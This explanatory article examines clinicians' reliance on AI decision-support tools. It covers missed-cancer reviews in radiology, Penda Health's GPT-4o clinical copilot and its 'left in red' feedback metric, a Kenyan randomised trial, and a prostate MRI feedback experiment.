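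The department shows reviewers the AI output exactly as the original reader saw it, but only after they have recorded their answers, because they might otherwise follow it themselves. Scores that the original reader did not see should come last, because a faint AI signal at the site of a known cancer looks far more meaningful than it was. Subelack and colleagues found that 25% of interval cancers had an AI score of at least 50 out of 100, but so did 13% of mammograms in a population without breast cancer. Checking the scores of the normal cases in the same set keeps reviewers from treating every raised score as a missed warning.

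The reviewers wait until then to look at the diagnostic images, confirm the site of the cancer and judge how visible it was. The English categories work well here. A case is "satisfactory" if there was no reason to recall the woman, "satisfactory with learning points" if the signs were subtle, and "unsatisfactory" only if the appearance was obviously malignant and all the reviewers would have recalled her. If the reviewers disagree, or think the cancer is obvious only with hindsight, the case goes in the middle category. This rule may excuse an occasional poor reading, but without it, reviewers who know the outcome would judge far too many misses to be obvious.

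The department should also record details of the workload and the interface, such as the length of the list, interruptions, the time of day, whether there was a second reader and whether the AI result had arrived before the report. It should note whether a negative result appeared as an empty image or as a green label reading "no findings", since the label is more likely to discourage a search. Of the Leeds cases, 37 (6%) involved system errors such as communication, IT and delayed reports, which more careful reading would not have prevented. Reviewers can easily blame a miss on a busy afternoon, whether or not it contributed, so they should collect the same details for some of the same person's correct readings.

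With this information, the department can classify the miss. A dismissed flag will appear in the AI log, and an overruled finding should appear in the notes of the consensus meeting. If neither is found, reviewers should label the case "joint miss, cause undetermined" and report the share of blind readers who found the cancer. They will be tempted to call the miss independent or induced because it makes a better story, but they should do so only with unusually direct evidence, such as a saved first opinion showing that the radiologist reported the cancer and then removed it.

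The last step is to decide who has to act. The response should depend on the case's category rather than the patient's outcome, because a death can make a difficult miss seem careless. In England, an unsatisfactory case triggers the duty of candour, a legal duty to tell patients openly when their care has gone wrong. The service must also log the case as a safety incident and send a form to the regional quality assurance team. For the other categories, the service shares the result with women who want to know.

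The vendor needs the images and the AI's version, settings and output, with the patient's identity removed. Chow and colleagues point out that US and EU rules require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. Some of the radiologists they interviewed thought hospitals should be compensated for gathering performance data on a vendor's behalf. Slow approval for sharing data was a common obstacle.

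A single miss rarely shows that a product is faulty, since no AI finds every cancer. A pattern of misses is more informative. If a service expects its AI to miss 4 cancers a year, chance alone would lead to 10 or more misses in fewer than one year in a hundred.

Regulators need to know about serious harm and faults that could affect other hospitals. In the United States, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer, and it must also report deaths to the Food and Drug Administration. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the national authority, so a hospital may start the process by telling the manufacturer. Neither system requires the hospital to prove that the AI caused the harm.

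### One case from start to finish

In Case A on Dr M's fictional feedback sheet, both Dr M and the AI missed a cancer behind the left collarbone. She had read the X-ray in February, eight months before the CT scan.

The department retrieves the AI's February record before the vendor's next update. The software had given the area behind the collarbone a score of 31, below its display threshold of 40, so it did not mark the area. The sheet's difficulty rating came from a blind reading in which six colleagues read a set of 30 X-rays, 24 of them normal. Two of the six found the nodule.

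The department then shows them the screen as Dr M saw it, followed by the hidden score. Seven of the 24 normal X-rays also contain an area that scored between 31 and 39, so the score is a weaker warning than it first appears. Lowering the threshold to 31 would have put new false marks on 29% of the normal X-rays, which few radiologists would tolerate.

After looking at the CT, all six colleagues can see the nodule on the X-ray. One of them calls it obvious, but she was among the four who missed it when they read the X-ray blind. The case goes in the middle category, "satisfactory with learning points".

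The logs show nothing unusual about Dr M's workload. The worklist displayed a green "AI: normal" label before she opened the image, but she read hundreds of other X-rays with the same label correctly, so the label alone can't explain the miss.

The clinician had no AI mark to dismiss, and no later meeting overruled her, so the department records a joint miss with an undetermined cause. Two of six colleagues found the nodule unaided, so the best estimate is that there was at most a one-in-three chance that the lack of an AI mark caused her to miss it. With only six readers, that upper limit could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

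The department replaces the green label with "no AI marks" and shows it only after the radiologist has opened the image. It also tests the AI on older X-rays with confirmed nodules. The AI marks 11 of 20 nodules behind the collarbone and 17 of 20 elsewhere in the lungs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, so the department sends the results to the vendor as a suspected weakness and asks whether other hospitals have seen the same thing.

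The patient's doctor told him about the missed nodule in October, as soon as the CT result arrived, and the hospital now offers to share the review's findings with him. Because the eight-month delay may have affected his treatment, the hospital also reports the case to the device regulator, listing the cause as undetermined. Dr M discusses the unmarked X-ray with her colleague, and they agree to use it at the next peer learning meeting.

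## What workplace studies of feedback find

In a feedback loop, a department measures how clinicians use the AI, gives each of them the result, they change what they do, and the department measures again. Most workplace research on reliance covers only the first step. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, for example, studied years of radiologists' responses to pulmonary embolism flags but did not give the radiologists the results.

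Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has made the fullest attempt at all four steps. Clinical officers see most of its patients. They can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of study and a one-year internship.

### An AI that clinicians had to ask for

Penda introduced its first tool based on a large language model in February 2024. The tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button in the medical record. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, while Penda ran training sessions and staff supported one another. Some clinicians used the tool only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when they felt confident, so it could not catch mistakes they made then.

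In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked the system for advice. The clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of those visits. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

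The second percentage is alarming, but it probably overstates reliance. It is the share of visits with harmful AI advice in which at least part of that advice appeared in the final record (67 of 115). When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who leaves that treatment in place agrees with the AI but may not have relied on it. Even so, the result is a warning against simply urging clinicians to follow the AI more often.

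Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 of the tool's outputs and found none harmful, but the physicians in the later review found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two groups probably applied different standards. A hospital that plans to push its staff to follow an AI's advice should have someone outside the project check the advice first.

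### The 2025 rollout

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run during every visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever a clinician finishes with an important field in the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician then sees a green tick, which needs no action; a yellow bell, which they can open or ignore; or a red pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the plan unchanged.

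OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. After the AI pointed out the anaemia, the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 Nairobi clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. For the control group, the AI ran in "shadow mode", in which the software stored its responses but never displayed them. Penda could therefore see which alerts the control clinicians would have received and how often they fixed the problem without prompting. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, although its two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579.

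During the first month, an induction period, clinicians received training, but Penda did not press them to act on the alerts. On 1 March, Penda began what the paper calls active deployment, which included the feedback.

### The "left in red" rate

Penda's managers wanted a single number for how often clinicians acted on the most serious alerts. When a clinician changes the record after a red alert, the AI runs again and usually turns yellow or green if the change has dealt with the problem. They therefore counted the visits in which it never did:

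left in red rate = visits in which the AI's last response in any category was red ÷ all visits

In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them good, and concluded that clinicians were ignoring useful advice.

From March, Penda sent each clinician who had the tool their own "left in red" rate and their decile among their peers. Many clinicians were surprised by their position. Cochrane's head-to-head trials support some comparison with peers. A respected colleague at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. At teaching sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.

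In the paper's graph, the rate started at 35–40% in both groups. By the end, it had fallen to 20% in the AI group and was still about 40% in the control group.

Perhaps half of the final 20-point gap arose because clinicians in the AI group began writing records that triggered fewer red alerts in the first place. The AI's first response was red in 45% of their visits at the start and 35% at the end, while the control group's rate stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the tool was teaching clinicians to avoid common mistakes. It may also have taught them to write notes that the AI rates well, which is useful only where its ratings match good care.

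The clinicians who most needed to improve responded least. The clinician at the 10th percentile, who did better than about nine in ten colleagues, went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. The middle of the group also improved considerably. At the 90th percentile, the share of visits left in red rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged. A decile ranking may not help such people much, because somebody has to be in the bottom tenth however much everyone improves.

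Penda had an advantage over a radiology department in volume. A typical clinician in the study contributed about 400 visits in 11 weeks, or roughly 150 a month. If a clinician's monthly rate were 30%, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 38%, which is precise enough to be useful to the clinician. A radiologist with 20 AI flags a month would need more than half a year to get an equally reliable figure.

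### Did the feedback reduce errors?

To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower, in relative terms, the AI group's error rate was than the control group's before and during active support.

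| | Induction period | Active support |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

During active support, clinicians made about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These are large effects for a tool that covers all of primary care.

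The evidence that active support increased the effect is weaker. Korom and colleagues call the effect significantly greater in the main period, but the intervals for the two periods overlap. A standard comparison of them gives p-values of about 0.18 for diagnosis and 0.07 for treatment, so chance could account for either increase, and about 0.04 for history. The effect on investigations was slightly smaller with active support than without it.

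Even if the increase was real, the study can't show that the personal rates caused it. Penda randomised access to the AI, but every clinician who had the AI also got the feedback. The control group helps to rule out changes that affected everyone, such as a different mix of illnesses in March, but it can't separate the effects of the several changes that reached only the AI group.

The clinicians might have improved without any feedback, since by March they had used the tool for a month. Changes to the software may also have helped. During the induction period, so many clinicians were using the AI at once that its responses slowed, and some arrived too late to be useful. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds. Early on, red alerts were also not reliably visible. One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the AI had raised several red alerts,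 and the investigators could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

Coaches also asked clinicians to write the record during the visit. Some had been completing it after the patient left the room, so the AI's warning about a prescription could appear when the patient was already at the pharmacy. This change alone could have made the alerts much easier to act on, whether or not clinicians knew their decile.

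A trial could isolate the effect of the feedback by giving every clinician the tool and the coaching, and randomly choosing who also receives their personal rate. Penda already had the data and a way to send it, so the trial would cost little more than the rollout did.

The ratings have limits. Physicians judged the written record, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes (about 600 characters versus 490 by the end), so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better documentation of the same care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median time with a clinician was also longer in the AI group, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the control group. A clinic without spare capacity would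 have to free up about three minutes per visit.

OpenAI paid for the study, supplied the model, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and writing. It says it also consulted on the tool's further development. Several other researchers worked for Penda. The raters did not know which group a visit belonged to, so the comparison between groups is fairly well protected from these interests. The interpretation of active support is less well protected, and OpenAI's description of it as "strikingly effective" is stronger than the study's design supports.

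### When leaving an alert in red is the right decision

The "left in red" rate counts every unresolved red alert as a failure, even if the alert was wrong. One clinician complained that the AI gave a red alert for injected medicines even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep anything down. A clinician who correctly gives the injection and leaves the alert red gets a worse score than one who switches to tablets that the patient can't keep down.

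Korom and colleagues checked whether the colours were meaningful by comparing them with the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a part of the visit, grouped by the AI's final colour for that part.

| Final colour | History | Investigations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
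| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Visits that ended in red were more likely to contain errors in diagnosis and treatment. The colour did not predict errors in investigations, so pressing clinicians to clear those alerts would probably have wasted their time. Even for diagnosis, the physicians found no error in more than half of the visits that ended in red. Some of those clinicians had presumably considered the alert and rejected it for a good reason, and doing so worsened their decile.

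In the green row, the physicians judged that a fifth of the diagnoses the AI passed were wrong, as were a third of the treatments. The rate doesn't count these joint misses, in which both the clinician and the AI missed the error, so a clinician could have many of them and still be in the top decile.

The rate measures whether clinicians resolve the AI's alerts, so it is closer to an override rate than to a measure of appropriate reliance. Penda used it to encourage staff and, as far as the paper describes, did not tie it to pay. If pay depended on the rate, clinicians would have a reason to reword a note until the pop-up went away.

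### The 2026 randomised trial

A separate trial of the same tool began at Penda's 16 clinics four days after the rollout ended (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

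The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
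| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The odds ratio for treatment failure, adjusted for clinic and clinician, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not significant. An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the raw percentages slightly favour the control group. The two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. The AI group had 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while the control group had 401 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group had more patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

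The estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

The quality of the records did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from the expert panel were about 1.7 times as high with the AI, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This fits the error reductions in the rollout. However, clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may have contained the AI's wording. The researchers also looked at specific decisions and found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria treatment or the treatment of high blood pressure, but some of those comparisons involved only a few dozen patients.

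### Why better records did not produce healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even meaningful improvements in clinicians' reasoning may change outcomes very little. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

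If clinicians' errors cause half of all treatment failures and the AI prevents 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.87%. A trial would need about 175,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have required the AI to prevent half of all failures.

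Patients' own reports are also a poor measure of some errors. In the 2025 rollout, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better after eight days, a difference that was not significant. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than patients given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied with one they didn't need.

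The trial therefore doesn't show that the better records failed to help patients, but a hospital can't assume that patients benefit because its clinicians' process scores have gone up. The same applies to the left in red rate, which is even less directly tied to patient outcomes than the physicians' ratings are.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it comes closer than the rollout to showing what happens without extra encouragement. But clinicians still received feedback, because Penda already ran regular audits, peer review and performance feedback for all its staff. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool a few weeks earlier and may have kept habits they learned from it. Both the existing feedback and any such habits would make the AI's effect look smaller.

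### A thousand red alerts

The trial also contains the most direct evidence of whether Penda's clinicians followed the AI when they should have. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 and mostly safe and appropriate in 424, a total of 91.8%. They rated 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

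They then judged whether the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice was justified. The counts come from the paper's flow chart.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The experts considered 71.6% of the decisions unjustified, which is strong evidence of under-reliance. In most of these cases, clinicians followed only part of the AI's recommendation rather than rejecting it outright. For instance, a clinician might order the recommended test but leave the unsuitable drug on the prescription. This would count as a success in a log that recorded only whether the clinician responded to the alert.

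Some complain that the left in red rate punishes justified refusals, and the table also shows how often these occurred. The experts found only 18 among the 232 alerts that clinicians rejected outright. At these clinics, acting on more of this tool's red alerts would usually have been right. With a less accurate tool, acting on more alerts could easily be wrong more often than right.

The experts disapproved of 15 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully. These look like over-reliance, and would become more common if a manager required clinicians to follow red alerts.

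The experts were probably somewhat harsh. They worked from the record and the AI's advice, so they could not know that a patient had refused a test or could not afford a drug. Seeing the AI's reasoning may also have made them more likely to agree with it. The sample included only red alerts, so it does not cover visits where the AI showed green but the clinician should have been worried.

### The prostate MRI experiment

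In Kenya, clinicians learned how often they had left alerts unresolved, but not how often they or the AI had been right. An experiment with radiologists did test feedback about accuracy, but it used stored scans outside routine care.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists from the United States and Europe to look for significant prostate cancer on MRI. Biopsies provided the reference standard. In the first round, each radiologist read 75 cases. For each case, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer.

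At least 30 days later, each of them received a personal results page. It listed their accuracy before and after seeing the AI's predictions, and the AI's accuracy. It also showed how often they had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their minds, and how many of those changes were right. They had to answer a question about the figures before continuing. They then read 100 cases, 50 of them from the first round, this time with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

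| On the 50 shared cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, first round | 62.5% |
| Radiologists with AI, first round | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, after feedback | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The feedback did not significantly improve accuracy or any other measure of performance. The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 78.4% of all second-round cases compared with 75.5% of final answers in the first round. But when they overruled it in the second round, they were right only 35% of the time, so they would have done better on average by always accepting its prediction.

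This null result is for a page that gave totals but no cases to learn from. A radiologist who learns that the AI is more accurate than she is knows that she should defer to it more often, but she doesn't know on which scans. Dr M's sheet would show her the nodule flag she wrongly rejected and suggest what to check next time, but whether that works better is untested.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback, because radiologists also began seeing the AI's prediction before making a diagnosis. In the first round, they made a diagnosis first and changed it in only about 20% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Seeing the prediction before committing to a diagnosis could by itself explain the small rise in agreement. With eight radiologists, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from feedback.

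### Buttons, dashboards and feedback that goes elsewhere

Other workplace studies that return reliance data to clinicians are hard to find. Several projects instead collect clinicians' opinions of the AI and send them to its developers.

The largest example is from Moscow. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports 8,406 feedback responses from 33 users of a mammography AI, who agreed with it in 79.2% of cases and disagreed in 20.8%. The project aimed to improve the model, and its testers and developers credit the monitoring with making the software more accurate. The clinicians did not get feedback in return, although the same data could have been used to show each radiologist which of their disagreements later proved correct.

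The "reject AI" button in Sergey Morozov's pilot project would collect similar data during routine reading. But unless somebody checks the rejected findings, a department would learn only that its radiologists disagree with the software.

Penda's experience suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are a poor measure of reliance, because clinicians can approve of advice without taking it. Its clinicians could use these buttons to rate each AI response. With the first version of the tool, they rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Yet in the sample of visits that physicians reviewed, clinicians had changed nothing in 62% of visits. In the 2025 rollout, they rated 12.5% of responses, and 94.5% of the ratings were positive, including during weeks when many red alerts went unresolved.

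In endoscopy, automated reports give clinicians feedback on detection but not on their use of AI. Hsu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the impact of power business intelligence on adenoma detection rate*, studied a dashboard at a Taiwanese hospital that draws on pathology data automatically, which removes much of the clerical work of feedback. They compared detection in 2021, before the dashboard, with detection in 2022. This comparison can't separate the dashboard's effect from the effects of other changes between the two years. The English colonoscopy trial by Catlow and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the feedback, but it didn't concern AI either.

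The next table sets out how far each study of AI use got through the loop.

| Study | Measured AI use | Gave clinicians the result | Change in practice | Measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda rollout | Left in red rate | Personal rate and decile, with coaching | Rate fell from 35–40% to 20% | Yes, throughout |
| Kenyan randomised trial | Review of 1,000 red alerts | Nothing beyond Penda's usual feedback | Not tested | No |
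| Prostate MRI experiment | Accuracy and changes of mind | One page of personal results | Slightly more agreement, no gain in accuracy | Yes, once |
| Moscow mammography | Agree or disagree responses | No, used to improve the software | Not tested | For the software |
| Pulmonary embolism study | Rejected flags and added findings | No | Fewer rejections over time, without feedback | Yes, for years |

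None of these studies randomised clinicians to receive feedback or go without it. The two that gave feedback and then measured performance again had conflicting results, but they are hard to compare. Penda gave feedback repeatedly, supported it with coaching and judged it mainly by whether clinicians resolved the AI's alerts. The radiologists received a single page of feedback, and the test was whether they became more accurate.

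Copying Penda's approach would also be risky where the alerts are worse. In the teleradiology survey about a tool for detecting brain haemorrhage, only 18.5% of the 65 radiologists agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said that the extra time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. If those radiologists are right about the tool, a monthly email showing who dismisses the most alerts would pressure the people who are using it correctly. Penda's managers had at least read a sample of red alerts before they asked anyone to act on more of them.
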